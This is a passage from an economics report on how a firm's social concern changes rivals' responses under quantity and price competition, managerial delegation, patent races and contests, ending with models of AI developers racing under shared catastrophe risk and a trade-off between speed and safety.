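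Buyers may also care less about the harm than its size justifies. In the model by Borsenberger and colleagues, buyers would pay 0.2 to avoid a unit of emissions that does damage worth 1. Even a firm that only maximizes profit therefore cuts its emissions per unit from 5 to 4.9. A firm that also counts 30% of the damage cuts them to 4.75. Buyers' willingness to pay for the improvement covers a little over half of the extra cost, and the firm bears the rest.

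The mode of competition still matters when buyers will pay more for green products. *Cournot–Bertrand comparisons under double managerial delegation contracts with sales and environmental incentives* (Xu and Lee, 2023) models such a market, in which owners reward their managers for both sales and environmental performance. Owners put more weight on sales and less on the environment when firms compete in quantities than when they compete in prices.

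It is less clear whether real customers pay more. Planer-Friedrich cites laboratory markets in which some sellers linked their products to a donation, and these markets gave mixed evidence on whether buyers would pay extra.

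## What rule separates retreat from escalation, and when does it mislead?

A rival retreats from an aggressive move if its best response slopes down and escalates if it slopes up. A firm can't tell from the slope alone whether it will earn more by caring about consumers or about harm. It also has to know how its profit depends on the rival's choice and which way the concern pushes its own choice.

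### Three signs

Suppose a firm has no social concern and then adopts a very small one. It now produces slightly more, or charges slightly less, than the amount that would earn it the most. This costs it almost nothing, because profit is flat at its peak. Almost all of the change in the firm's profit therefore comes from the rival's response, and it equals

(effect of the rival's choice on the firm's profit) × (slope of the rival's best response) × (change in the firm's own choice)

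If firms compete in quantities, concern for consumers leads a firm to produce more. The rival's best response slopes down, so the rival produces less, which raises the firm's profit. If they compete in prices, concern leads the firm to charge less. The rival's best response now slopes up, so the rival also cuts its price, which lowers the firm's profit.

With γ = 0.5, the product is −0.2 × −0.25 × 0.32 = 0.016 when firms compete on quantity and 0.222 × 0.25 × −0.178 = −0.0099 when they compete on price. A weight of 0.01 on consumer surplus therefore raises the firm's profit by about 0.00016 under quantity competition and lowers it by about 0.0001 under price competition.

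A firm that takes harm into account moves its output or price in the opposite direction, which reverses both results. The table lists the signs in the same order as the formula.

| | Firms choose quantities | Firms choose prices |
|---|---|---|
| Firm cares about consumers | (−)(−)(+): firm gains, rival cuts output | (+)(+)(−): firm loses, rival cuts price |
| Firm counts harm | (−)(−)(−): firm loses, rival raises output | (+)(+)(+): firm gains, rival raises price |

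A rival responds less when each unit costs more to make than the last, as in the emission tax model of Xu and colleagues. With γ = 0.5, the rival in that model adds an eighth of a unit for each unit that a harm-counting firm cuts, compared with a quarter of a unit when production is free.

The rule on profit works only when firms' social concern is small, because the profit lost grows quickly as a firm moves away from its most profitable choice. The rule also assumes that adopting the concern costs nothing. Hirose and colleagues use the same breakdown to prove their results on emission caps, adding a term for cleanup costs. That term starts at zero in their model.

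### Top dogs and puppy dogs

Fudenberg and Tirole (1984), in *The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look*, named the four cases in the table. They sorted commitments by whether each makes a firm tough or soft, and whether its rivals then become tough or soft.

A "top dog" commits to being tough so that its rivals will be soft, like a quantity-setting firm that cares about consumers. A "fat cat" commits to being soft so that its rivals will be soft too, like a price-setting firm that takes harm into account. The other two types do better by avoiding a commitment. A "puppy dog" avoids one that would make both it and its rivals tough, such as concern for consumers when firms set prices. A firm with a "lean and hungry look" avoids one that would make it soft and its rivals tough, such as concern about harm when firms set quantities.

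*The Fudenberg-Tirole Taxonomy*, an online summary, gives an example in which the top dog enters an audio market on a large scale to keep Sony out. The slope of the rival's best response matters much less for keeping a rival out than for softening one already in the market. A potential entrant stays out if it expects to lose money, however it would have responded after entering.

Even a price-setting firm may profit from concern for consumers if that concern keeps a rival out. Suppose a street has one pizzeria, and a second would cost $1,175 a night to run. If the first owner cares only about money, the newcomer would take in $1,200, so it enters, and the first pizzeria also takes in $1,200. If the first owner instead puts a weight of 0.1 on consumer surplus, the newcomer can expect only $1,167 and stays out, and the first pizzeria takes in $2,019.

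### What owners pay their managers to do

The same rule explains the managers' contracts in Fershtman and Judd's model. A bonus for each unit sold pushes a manager in the same direction as concern for consumers, while a charge for each unit works like concern about harm.

Suppose both owners in the running example can choose such a bonus or charge, again with γ = 0.5. If the firms compete in quantities, each owner pays a bonus of 0.053 a unit, and the price falls from 0.400 to 0.368. If they compete in prices, each owner charges the manager 0.045 a unit, and the price rises from 0.333 to 0.364. With these contracts, the price is almost the same in both modes.

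Sklivas (1987) described the same pattern in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, where incentive contracts bring quantity-setting firms closer to perfect competition and price-setting firms closer to collusion. Fershtman and Judd add that owners distort their managers' incentives less when they are unsure about costs, and more when the two firms' costs tend to move together.

The rule also works for owners who want something other than profit, but the signs may change. In Xu and colleagues' study of a state-owned firm, the state does the opposite of the private owner. It rewards its manager for protecting the environment when firms compete in quantities and does the reverse when they compete in prices.

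This makes sense if the state wants the private firm to sell more. Firms with few competitors tend to produce too little, so the state should want this unless pollution does a lot of damage. When firms choose quantities, the state can get the private firm to expand by having its own firm produce less. When they choose prices, it can get the private firm to charge less by lowering its own firm's price.

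### When a quantity-setting rival expands

The shortcut "quantities are strategic substitutes and prices are strategic complements" can fail if the demand curve bends sharply.

Planer-Friedrich and Sahm give a condition for two equal firms that sell identical products and put the same weight θ on consumer surplus. If one firm raises its weight slightly, the other cuts its output if

(1 − θ)p′ + (1 − 2θ)Qp″ < 0

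Here Q is total output, p′ is how much the price changes when Q rises by a unit, and p″ is how quickly p′ changes as Q rises. Since higher output lowers the price, p′ is negative. For a straight demand curve, p″ is zero, so the condition holds for any θ below 1.

When a rival sells more, the price drops, which makes a firm's next unit less profitable. But if the demand curve also flattens as total sales rise, selling another unit lowers the price of the firm's existing sales by less, which makes that unit more profitable. The firm retreats if the lower price reduces the unit's profit by more than the flatter curve raises it.

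The bend in the demand curve matters less when both firms care more about consumers, because they then mind lowering the price less. At θ = 1/2 it doesn't matter at all, because each firm has half the market and counts half of all buyers' gains as its own. A price cut therefore loses each firm exactly as much on its own sales as it gains from buyers' savings.

(The thesis says that the rival retreats only if this condition holds, but the derivation loses a ½ in front of Qp″. The condition as printed guarantees a retreat, but a rival may also retreat without it. This happens, for example, when two equal profit maximizers face the price 1/√Q.)

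The opposite response occurs if, for example, the price is 32/Q^1.5 and each unit costs 1 to make. Two profit maximizers then produce 2 units each and sell them at a price of 4. If one firm produces an extra 0.1, the other maximizes its profit by adding about 0.03. A small concern for consumers would lower a firm's own profit here, as it does in price competition. If both firms put a weight above 1/6 on consumers, each would again retreat when the other expanded.

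Buyers in this example are not very sensitive to price, and a 10% increase reduces sales by only about 6%. Demand for a vital medicine might look like this.

The rival's size can also matter. When the price is 1/√Q, a profit-maximizing rival retreats if it has less than two thirds of the market, but expands if it has more. A large firm benefits most from a flatter demand curve, because a drop in price affects more of its sales. A small cooperative might therefore cause a dominant firm to expand where a smaller rival would have retreated.

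In *Efficiency Loss in a Cournot Oligopoly with Convex Market Demand*, Tsitsiklis and Xu (2012) say that quantities are strategic substitutes if the demand curve is "not too convex", meaning it doesn't flatten too quickly. They also note that researchers often use convex curves, including the kind in these examples, to study oligopoly and marketing. So a model's prediction about retreat may depend on a demand curve that its author chose for convenience.

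### Printers and ink

The shortcut also fails when people use the two products together. If the ink maker sells more ink, people will pay more for a printer, so the printer maker wants to produce more too. Quantities are then strategic complements, but the printer maker's expansion raises the ink maker's profit, so it isn't an escalation.

When γ = −0.5, each firm produces 0.667 and earns 0.444 without social concern. If only one firm adopts its most profitable weight, about 0.24, it earns 0.446 and its rival earns 0.460. The rival gains more because it benefits from the first firm's extra output without having to overproduce. If both firms choose their weights, each picks 0.219 and earns 0.461, which is more than without social concern, so the prisoner's dilemma from the strawberry market disappears. Consumers also gain.

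If the same two firms set prices instead, their best responses slope down. When printers become cheaper, people want more ink, and the ink maker raises its price. The higher ink price cancels part of the benefit of the cheaper printer, so concern for consumers still lowers the printer maker's profit.

Switching from competing to complementary products reverses the slope of the rival's best response, but it also reverses the effect of the rival's choice on the firm. The two changes cancel, so a small concern for consumers still raises the firm's profit when firms choose quantities, but not when they choose prices.

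### Answering concern with concern

A rival may respond by changing its own social concern as well as its output or price, and these two responses can go in different directions.

In Planer-Friedrich and Sahm's quantity-setting model, weights on consumer surplus are strategic substitutes, so a company that starts a social programme after its competitor does isn't necessarily escalating. It may have chosen a smaller programme than it would have if its competitor hadn't started one.

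Hino and Zennyo (2015), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Strategic Relationships*, get the same result for consumer surplus, but a different one when owners tell their managers to care about total welfare, which includes both firms' profits. An owner's most profitable weight is then

1 / (2 − the rival's weight)

An owner's best weight is 1/2 against a rival with no concern, 2/3 against a rival with a weight of 1/2, and 3/4 against a rival with a weight of 2/3. Each owner wants a higher weight than the other's, so both weights rise to 1, the price falls to cost and neither firm makes a profit. Weights are strategic complements even though outputs are strategic substitutes.

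The strawberry growers show why. An owner does best if the manager brings 600 crates, whatever weight the other owner has chosen. But a rival manager who cares more brings more berries, which makes the owner's manager want to bring fewer. To get back to 600, the owner needs a manager who cares more too. If both owners succeed, their managers bring 1,200 crates in total and have to give the berries away.

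If production costs nothing and demand is linear, concern for total welfare leads to the same best responses as concern for a firm's own customers, and the weights again rise to 1.

The order in which firms commit can also matter. When the firms put weight on consumer surplus, the one that commits first earns more. When they put weight on total welfare, the first firm does best to choose no concern. The second then chooses a weight of 1/2, brings 600 crates and earns $1,800, while the first brings 300 and earns $900.

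The three signs mislead here. They suggest that the first firm would gain from a little social concern, because its rival would cut output. But the second owner hasn't chosen a weight yet and will choose whatever weight leads to 600 crates, so the first firm's concern doesn't make its rival retreat.

### Who chooses the mode?

The rule takes the mode of competition as given, but firms may be able to choose it. In Singh and Vives's model, firms prefer quantity contracts if their products are substitutes and price contracts if they are complements.

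In the pizza example, a pizzeria that could commit to selling a fixed number of pizzas for whatever they fetch would take in about $1,295, whichever contract its neighbour chose, compared with about $1,200 if it committed to a price. The neighbour can't win customers by undercutting a pizzeria that will sell all its pizzas anyway, so it keeps its own price higher.

The commitment has to be binding. *Price Competition vs. Quantity Competition* (1985) studies firms that choose whether to set a price or a quantity, and its level, at the same time. For a given guess about its rival's choice, a firm that sets a price is also setting the quantity that would sell at that price. Without uncertainty about demand, any combination of contract types can therefore be an equilibrium, including one firm setting a price while the other sets a quantity.

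The comparison between price and quantity competition also changes with more than two firms. Häckner (2000), in *A Note on Price and Quantity Competition in Differentiated Oligopolies*, found that high-quality firms may then earn more by competing in prices than in quantities, even when the products are substitutes.

A firm's goals can also change whether it chooses to compete on price or quantity. Fanti and Scrimitore, in *How to compete?*, cite Matsumura and Ogawa (2012), who studied a state-owned firm that maximizes total welfare and competes with a private firm. In that case, both firms choose to compete on price.

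The running example with γ = 0.5 shows why competing on price suits both firms. If they choose quantities, the state firm produces until its price falls to zero, and the private firm earns 0.082. If they choose prices, the state firm charges 0.143, because a lower price would draw customers away from the private firm, which already sells too little. The private firm then earns 0.109, and total welfare rises from 0.612 to 0.626.

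A socially concerned firm falls between a profit maximizer and a state-owned firm. Kopel (2015) found that its best contract depends on how much it cares and how strongly the two products compete. Its concern can also change which firm earns more, and price competition may even be worse for welfare than quantity competition.

In the running example, the concerned firm prefers a quantity contract if its weight on consumer surplus is below about 0.42, and a price contract if its weight is higher. This assumes it chooses the contract that gives it the highest V. If its owners chose the contract for profit alone, they would still prefer a quantity contract at a weight of 0.45. Once a concerned firm with that weight has committed to a price, its rival also does better with a price contract.

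A small social concern at one firm makes its rival sell less, but a concern strong enough to switch the firms from competing in quantities to competing in prices makes the rival sell more than it did at the start. Before the other firm had any concern, the rival sold 0.400 units at a price of 0.400. When the other firm's concern has a weight of 0.45, the rival would sell 0.354 units at 0.354 if the firms still competed in quantities, but it sells 0.411 units at 0.308 once they compete in prices.

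## In a winner-take-all race, does the rival speed up or give up?

When one firm in a winner-take-all race starts to work harder, its rival may speed up or ease off. The response depends on when the firms pay for their effort, how evenly matched they are, and how reliably the harder worker wins.

Social concern affects a race by changing the value of winning, which is how much better off a firm considers itself if it wins than if it loses. Suppose two drug companies are racing for a patent that would earn the winner $1 billion. A company that cares about patients and would sell them the drug cheaply might value winning at $2 billion. A company that worries about side effects, but only those of drugs it sells itself, might value winning at $500 million.

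The table shows how hard the rival works if it cares only about money and so always values winning at 1. Each row comes from a different model. ("Effort" means something slightly different in each, so the numbers are comparable along a row but not down a column.)

| Rival's effort when the concerned firm values winning at | 0.5 | 1 (no concern) | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms pay until someone wins | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
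| Firms pay at the start | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Lottery contest | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| All-pay auction (average) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The rival's effort rises along the first row and falls along the second. In the other two rows, it peaks in the middle, so the rival reduces its effort whether the concerned firm becomes more or less eager to win.

### When firms pay until someone wins

The first row uses the model from *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980). Each firm picks a speed, which is its chance of making the invention per year. At a speed of 0.5, the invention takes two years on average. In the example, working at speed x costs x²/2 a year, and both firms stop paying as soon as one wins.

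If the rival works at speed y and the firm discounts the future at a rate r, the firm's expected payoff is

W = (Vx − x²/2) / (x + y + r)

V is the firm's value of winning. The numerator is what the firm expects to gain per year while the race lasts. The denominator is the rate at which the race ends or the future loses its value. The example sets the discount rate, r, at 0.5, which makes both firms very impatient.

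A slightly higher speed adds V − x to the top line. It also brings the end of the race closer, and when the race ends the firm loses W, the value of still being in it. At the best speed these two effects balance, so

x = V − W

A faster rival lowers W, because the race will probably end sooner, with the rival winning. The firm then has less to lose by ending the race itself, so it works faster. The firms' efforts are therefore strategic complements for any cost that rises at an increasing rate with speed.

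If neither firm has a social concern, W is 0.23 and both work at a speed of 0.77. If one firm values winning at 2, it works at a speed of 1.33. Its rival's W drops to 0.18, so the rival speeds up to 0.82.

Suppose a lab is deciding whether to hire another chemist. If its rival is working fast, the chemist is less likely to help it win, but the race will probably end sooner, so the lab will pay the chemist's salary for less time. In this model, the saving on salary matters more, so a faster rival makes the lab more willing to hire.

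### When firms pay at the start

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, had earlier studied almost the same race, but with firms that pay for their speed before it begins, for example by building a laboratory. The payoff is then

Vx / (x + y + r) − x²/2

The first part is the same expected prize as before. It rises with the firm's own speed x at the rate V(y + r)/(x + y + r)². When the rival speeds up, this rate rises if x is greater than y + r and falls if x is less. So a firm responds to a faster rival by speeding up only if its own speed exceeds the rival's by more than r.

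The r appears because impatience has the same effect as an extra competitor. A prize that loses value at a rate of 0.5 a year is worth the same as one that a third party might win at that rate. A faster rival makes a firm want to speed up only if the firm is already faster than its rival and this hypothetical third party combined.

When two firms start level, neither is far enough ahead to respond to more effort from the other by raising its own. Their efforts are therefore strategic substitutes, meaning that each firm eases off when the other works harder. In the example, the rival's effort falls from 0.47 to 0.44 when the concerned firm values winning at 2, and rises to 0.48 when the concerned firm values winning at 0.5. The concerned firm would have to value winning at about 3.4 before it led by enough to work harder when the rival did.

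The two models also give different results when more firms join. As the number of identical firms goes from one to two to three, each firm's speed rises from 0.62 to 0.77 to 0.84 if they pay as they go, but falls from 0.50 to 0.47 to 0.43 if they pay at the start, as in Loury's model. Even in Loury's model, the invention arrives sooner with more firms because their combined speed still rises.

Most real projects involve both upfront and ongoing costs. A drug company builds laboratories in advance and pays for clinical trials as it goes, so these models don't settle whether its rival will speed up or slow down. They suggest that the response may be small, though. When the firms start out equal, each extra unit of one firm's speed leads the rival to raise its own by about 0.11 units in Lee and Wilde's model and to cut it by about 0.10 in Loury's.

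### The lottery contest

The third row is a contest in which a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Economists often call it a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who introduced it in 1980.

A raffle works this way. Suppose the prize is a bicycle worth $100, tickets cost $1, and only two neighbours, Ana and Ben, enter. If both simply want the bicycle, each buys 25 tickets.

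Now suppose Ana would give the bicycle to a school and values that at $200. She buys 44 tickets and Ben buys 22. Suppose instead that she values winning at $100 but is fond of Ben, and would be half as pleased to see him win as to win herself. She then gains only $50 by beating him, so she buys 11 tickets, and Ben again buys 22.

If Ana holds 25 tickets, Ben's 25th ticket raises his chance of winning by a little over one percentage point, which is worth $1.02 to him. If she holds 44, there are so many tickets in the drum that his 25th is worth only 94 cents. If she holds 11, Ben is already well ahead, and another ticket mostly competes with his own, so it is worth 87 cents. In the last two cases, the ticket costs more than it is worth.

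More generally, a firm's best response to effort y is

√(Vy) − y

The firm's effort rises until its rival's effort, y, reaches a quarter of V, then falls, reaching zero when y equals V. The slope follows Loury's rule with r set to zero, so when the rival increases its effort, the firm increases its own if it is ahead and reduces it if it is behind. Possajennikov (2008), in *Commitment in Symmetric Contests*, derives the same hump-shaped pattern for any contest in which effort first passes through a function with constant or diminishing returns.

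In equilibrium, Ben spends his value of winning times his chance of winning times Ana's chance of winning. That is $100 × ½ × ½ = $25 in an even raffle, and $100 × ⅓ × ⅔ = $22 if either of them is twice as keen as the other. Ben buys the same number of tickets whether he is discouraged by a keen Ana or relaxed against a fond one, but his expected gain is $11 in the first case and $44 in the second.

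Kirkegaard (2024), in *Log-Supermodular Contests*, finds the same pattern beyond raffles, in a wide family of two-player contests where effort and luck together determine each player's performance and the better performance wins. A contestant works hardest when its chance of winning is one half. If the favourite gets stronger, the two efforts move further apart, as when Ana's value rises to $200, but if the underdog gets weaker, both work less, as when her value falls to $50.

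Kirkegaard's result assumes that both contestants face the same kind of luck. If one product developer has steadier results and the other has wilder ideas, the favourite may not work harder when its rival does.

### Favourites and underdogs

So far, Ana and Ben have bought their tickets at the same time. The raffle changes if Ana can buy hers first while Ben watches.

If she values the bicycle at $200, she does best to buy 100 tickets. Ben's first ticket would then give him less than a 1% chance of a $100 prize, so he buys none. If she gains only $50 by winning, she does best to buy 6 tickets instead of 11, and Ben responds by buying 19 instead of 22.

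*Strategic Behavior in Contests* (Dixit, 1987) shows that the favourite commits to more effort than it would choose in a simultaneous contest, and the underdog commits to less. Both want the rival to try less hard. The favourite's extra effort discourages the underdog, while the underdog's lower effort gives the favourite less to worry about.

A concerned firm that is already behind may therefore get a better response from the leader by visibly slowing down than by pushing harder, because pushing harder makes the race more even and the leader works harder too.

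### When the harder worker always wins

Ben could win the raffle with a single ticket, but in the all-pay auction (the fourth row of the table), whoever makes the greatest effort always wins and everyone else's effort is wasted. For example, two engineering firms might each build a prototype for a customer who will buy the better one.

If one firm's effort were predictable, the other could win by doing slightly more, or save its money by doing nothing, so both firms randomize. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) worked out how they do so in equilibrium in *The all-pay auction with complete information*. If both value winning at 1, each picks an effort between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely. Average effort is 0.50, and neither firm makes a profit on average.

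If the concerned firm values winning at 2, it still picks an effort between 0 and 1 in the same way. But its rival now makes no effort half the time and behaves as before the other half, so the rival's average effort drops to 0.25.

The rival gives up this often because the concerned firm could work harder, even though it works no harder than before. The concerned firm can guarantee itself a gain of 1 by choosing an effort of 1, which the rival will never exceed. So it will choose an effort close to zero only if that also gains it 1 on average, which requires the rival to stay out half the time.

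If the concerned firm values winning at 0.5 instead, the rival never needs an effort above 0.5. It spreads its effort evenly between 0 and 0.5, so it averages 0.25 again. This time the concerned firm, not the rival, stays out half the time.

The lottery contest and the all-pay auction are two cases of the same model, in which each effort is raised to some power before the shares are worked out. The power measures how decisive the race is, meaning how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. A power of 1 gives the lottery, and an infinitely high power gives the all-pay auction. When the concerned firm's value rises, the rival cuts its effort, and the cut is larger in a more decisive race. If the value rises from 1 to 2, the rival's effort falls by 3% at a power of ½, by 11% at a power of 1, and by half in the all-pay auction.

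With three firms, one may give up entirely. Suppose two firms value winning at 1 and 0.9, and a concerned firm that values it at 2 joins them. In equilibrium, the firm at 0.9 stops trying. *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* (Hillman and Riley, 1989) uses this kind of discouragement to explain why few groups lobby government for favours, and why those that do spend little compared with what they could win.

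In an example from Baye and colleagues, the keener contestant represents consumers. Several producers lobby for a monopoly, while a consumer organization lobbies for a price equal to cost. If the organization wins, consumers gain the profit the monopolist would have made, plus the value of the sales its high price would have prevented. The organization therefore values winning more than any producer does.

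With linear demand and no production costs, a monopoly is worth 0.25 to a producer in the report's usual units, and preventing it is worth 0.375 to consumers. In the equilibrium where only one producer ever lobbies, that producer spends nothing a third of the time, and its average spending is a third lower than it would be against a rival with the same amount at stake.

### Does it pay to want to win?

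If its rival eases off enough, a firm that wants to win for others' sake may also end up with more money, as the strawberry cooperative did. Suppose the prize is worth 1 in cash to either firm, and the extra value the concerned firm places on winning brings it no money.

A rival's effort always hurts the firm, and social concern raises the firm's own effort, so the effect of a small concern on profit depends on how the rival responds to that effort. The firm loses money in Lee and Wilde's model, where the rival responds with more effort (a positive slope), and gains in Loury's, where the rival responds with less (a negative slope). But even the most profitable value of winning in Loury's model, about 1.05, raises profit by less than a tenth of a percent.

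In the lottery contest, the slope of the rival's response is zero when the firms start level, so a small concern has almost no effect on profit. A larger one lowers profit, from 0.25 without concern to 0.22 if the firm values winning at either 2 or 0.5. Possajennikov proved that in an even two-player contest of this kind, no commitment of any size raises a player's payoff.

That result holds only if the race is fairly indecisive. Possajennikov cites work by Baye and Shin showing that a player can gain from commitment when the power in the formula is between about 1.41 and 2. In the all-pay auction, the firm gains whether its concern makes it value winning more or less. Its average profit rises from zero to 0.25 if it values winning at 2, and to 0.125 if it values winning at 0.5. The profit starts at zero because two evenly matched firms together spend, on average, as much as the prize is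 worth.

The zero slope also requires exactly two contestants. With three equal firms, each is behind the other two combined, so each eases off when one of the others works harder. If one of the three values winning at 1.5, each rival cuts its effort from 0.222 to 0.188, and the firm's profit rises from 0.111 to 0.125. Dixit shows more generally that with many players and no odds-on favourite, any player would gain by committing to extra effort.

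### When firms can see who is ahead

In these four models, no firm can fall behind once the race has started. In Lee and Wilde's model, for instance, a firm that has worked for ten years is no closer to the invention than one that has just started. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) studied races in which experience improves a firm's chances and firms can see each other's progress.

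In their first example, a firm's chance of success grows with the time it has spent on research. The prize would cover one firm's costs, but not those of two firms that both carried on to the end. If neither can speed up, a firm that started a day earlier stays a day ahead, and would be the first to reach the point where carrying on is worthwhile even against a rival. Both firms can see that the follower would have to quit then, so the follower quits at once. Even the smallest lead is enough to make it quit, although success depends partly on luck and the follower would have almost as good a chance of winning if it stayed in.

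The follower keeps going if it has some hope of taking the lead. In a second example, research has two stages, and a firm that is behind in the first stage may still complete that stage before its rival.

Suppose each stage takes two years on average, each lab spends $200 million a year, the prize is $1 billion, and the labs discount the future at 10% a year. Once one lab finishes the first stage, the other's chance of catching up is worth about $136 million a year, which is less than it spends, so it quits. The leader's position is then worth $500 million. Both labs are willing to compete for that position in the first stage, because a year's work there is worth $250 million, which is more than they spend.

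Now suppose one lab cares so much about the drug that it values winning at more than about $1.28 billion. It will stay in the race even after falling behind. The other lab can no longer expect to be unopposed if it finishes the first stage first, so a year's work is worth $198 million to it. That is less than the $200 million it would spend, so it never enters. The margin is narrow in this example, but it shows that a firm may discourage a rival just by being known not to give up.

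Firms also keep racing when their work is hidden, because a follower may catch up before the leader notices. In another model from the same paper, the race gets closer to one in which even the smallest lead determines the winner as the delay before firms see each other's efforts gets shorter.

In these examples, a trailing firm eventually drops out or stays in. If firms can adjust their effort instead, they respond more gradually. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader works harder than the follower and that efforts rise as the gap closes. Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found the same in a two-stage race, where both firms speed up if the follower catches up.

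So the same burst of effort can have opposite effects. If a concerned firm uses it to catch up with the leader, the leader works harder, but if the two are level and it uses the burst to pull away, its rival loses heart. (This leaves out races in which progress endangers everyone, such as the one modelled by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*.)

### A public firm in a patent race

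A firm that maximizes society's welfare doesn't fit the table at the start of this section, because it also gains when its rival makes the invention. Delbono and Denicolò considered such a firm in 1993 as a way to regulate innovation. Lee and Wilde's model, with the same costs as before, shows how a private rival might respond to such a firm.

Suppose first that the winner captures the invention's whole value, so society gains 1 whoever wins. Two private firms would each work at 0.77, but 0.50 each would be best for society. They work too hard because part of each firm's gain from speeding up comes from reducing the other's chance of winning, which doesn't benefit society. Loury also found that private firms invest too much.

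If one of the two becomes a public firm, it counts both firms' costs and is indifferent to which one wins. It slows to 0.52, and the private firm slows to 0.73 because its rival is now less of a threat. Society's expected gain rises from 0.465 to 0.484, out of a possible 0.500.

The public firm doesn't stop altogether, because it still wants the invention to arrive soon. In the raffle, someone is sure to win the bicycle, so the public firm would buy no tickets and its neighbour could win with just one.

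The result changes if society gains more than the patent holder earns. With a new product, a straight-line demand curve and a patent that never expires, society gains 1.5 if a private firm wins and earns 1, and 2 if a public firm wins and sells at cost. The public firm then has good reasons both to hurry and to win. It works at a rate of 0.96, and its private rival speeds up from 0.77 to 0.79.

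## What changes when racing endangers everyone?

In the races in the last section, a rival can win the prize but can't destroy it. If fast development can cause a disaster that ruins every firm, each firm's speed also affects how much is left to win.

Suppose two crews are tunnelling into the same hill for gold. The first crew to reach the gold keeps it, but hurried digging weakens the hill, and a collapse would bury both tunnels. A crew that sees the other hurrying has less to lose by hurrying too, because the hill may collapse anyway. It also has less to gain, because a collapse may bury the gold before anyone reaches it.

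These two effects can cancel exactly. Suppose hurrying raises a crew's chance of arriving first from 50% to 60%, but cuts the chance that the hill holds by a tenth. If the gold is worth $100,000 and the other crew's digging is safe, hurrying raises the crew's expected gain from $50,000 to $54,000. If the other crew's digging halves the chance that the hill holds, hurrying raises the expected gain from $25,000 to $27,000. Hurrying adds 8% in both cases, though the dollar amounts are smaller in the second.

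So even when the danger is shared, a rival's response to a concerned firm slowing down depends on where the danger comes from and what the rival expects to happen next. The models below make different assumptions about both.

### How much a team minds losing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gave an early model of such a race. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

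A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 after a disaster. The paper calls e "enmity". A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, n teams with the same enmity e each choose a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1, which is complete safety. With μ = 1, two teams with an enmity of 1 choose 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, it is 80%. Two teams with an enmity of 0.5 choose complete safety.

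The paper gives every team the same enmity, but its payoffs also show how a hostile team responds to a friendlier one. If one of two teams lowers its enmity from 1 to 0.5, that team raises its safety from 0.50 to 0.78. The other team raises its safety from 0.50 to 0.68, although its enmity is still 1. The chance of disaster falls to 28%. The hostile team now wins 60% of the time even with the extra safety, so it gains more from reducing the risk that a win ends in disaster.

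Safety levels are therefore strategic complements here, and they can also fall together. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach the equilibrium by each cutting safety a little whenever the others do.

Knowing more about capabilities makes this race more dangerous. With two hostile teams and μ = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, and stays at 67% if each also learns its rival's. When both teams know both capabilities, the leading team's safety equals its lead divided by e. A team that leads a hostile rival by 0.3 therefore chooses a safety of 0.3, because if it were any safer, the rival would gain by cutting its own safety enough to overtake.

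### Splitting resources between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm splits limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of disaster. If more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed.

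According to a 2026 article from the Harris School of Public Policy, where two of the three authors work, competitors should slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to more safety and a slower pace, and every firm may end up better off. A firm might then make such a commitment for profit alone, just as a price-setting firm may profit from taking harm into account because its rival responds by raising its own price.

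A government project that puts safety first could also make private firms more cautious. In the patent race without shared danger, by contrast, a public firm with good reason to hurry made its private rival speed up.

The model also has a critical number of firms, above which a firm's expected value from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative. Firms race even then. Dziuda explains that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

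The same critical number of firms determines whether extra resources are dangerous. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms, it may also make AGI safer because they put some of those resources into safety. A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in a market with only a few firms.

### Pacing when safety work sets the limit

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow the development of capabilities so that safety work could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

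Each firm can develop at any speed from 0 to 1 and change it at any time, and each sees the other's progress. Safety advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the safety level. Above that level, a disaster can strike at any moment and end both firms' profits for good, and the danger never falls as the distance grows. Until then, a firm's profit is

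e^(αA − βB)

where A is the firm's capability and B is its rival's. A firm racing at full speed adds α to the growth rate of its own profit and takes β from its rival's, with α larger than β.

Suppose the two firms are level with each other and with safety. If they both race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), but they risk a disaster. The effective hazard is the constant disaster rate that would give racing from this point the same value as it has under the actual danger, which may rise over time. If the effective hazard exceeds (1 − g)(α − β), both firms are better off pacing.

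A leader whose rival will race no matter what gives up (1 − g)α in growth by slowing to the speed of safety, because the rival's progress continues either way. In return, the leader avoids the danger until the rival catches up. Slowing down is worthwhile if the effective hazard is above (1 − g)α.

These two cutoffs give three cases:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing is not.
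- If it is between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The leader starts level with safety and 0.1 ahead of its rival. If it slows to the speed of safety while the rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. The table shows the value of the leader's future profits as a multiple of its current profit per unit of time. The paper gives the first two values for a hazard of 0.9, and the others follow from the same formulas.

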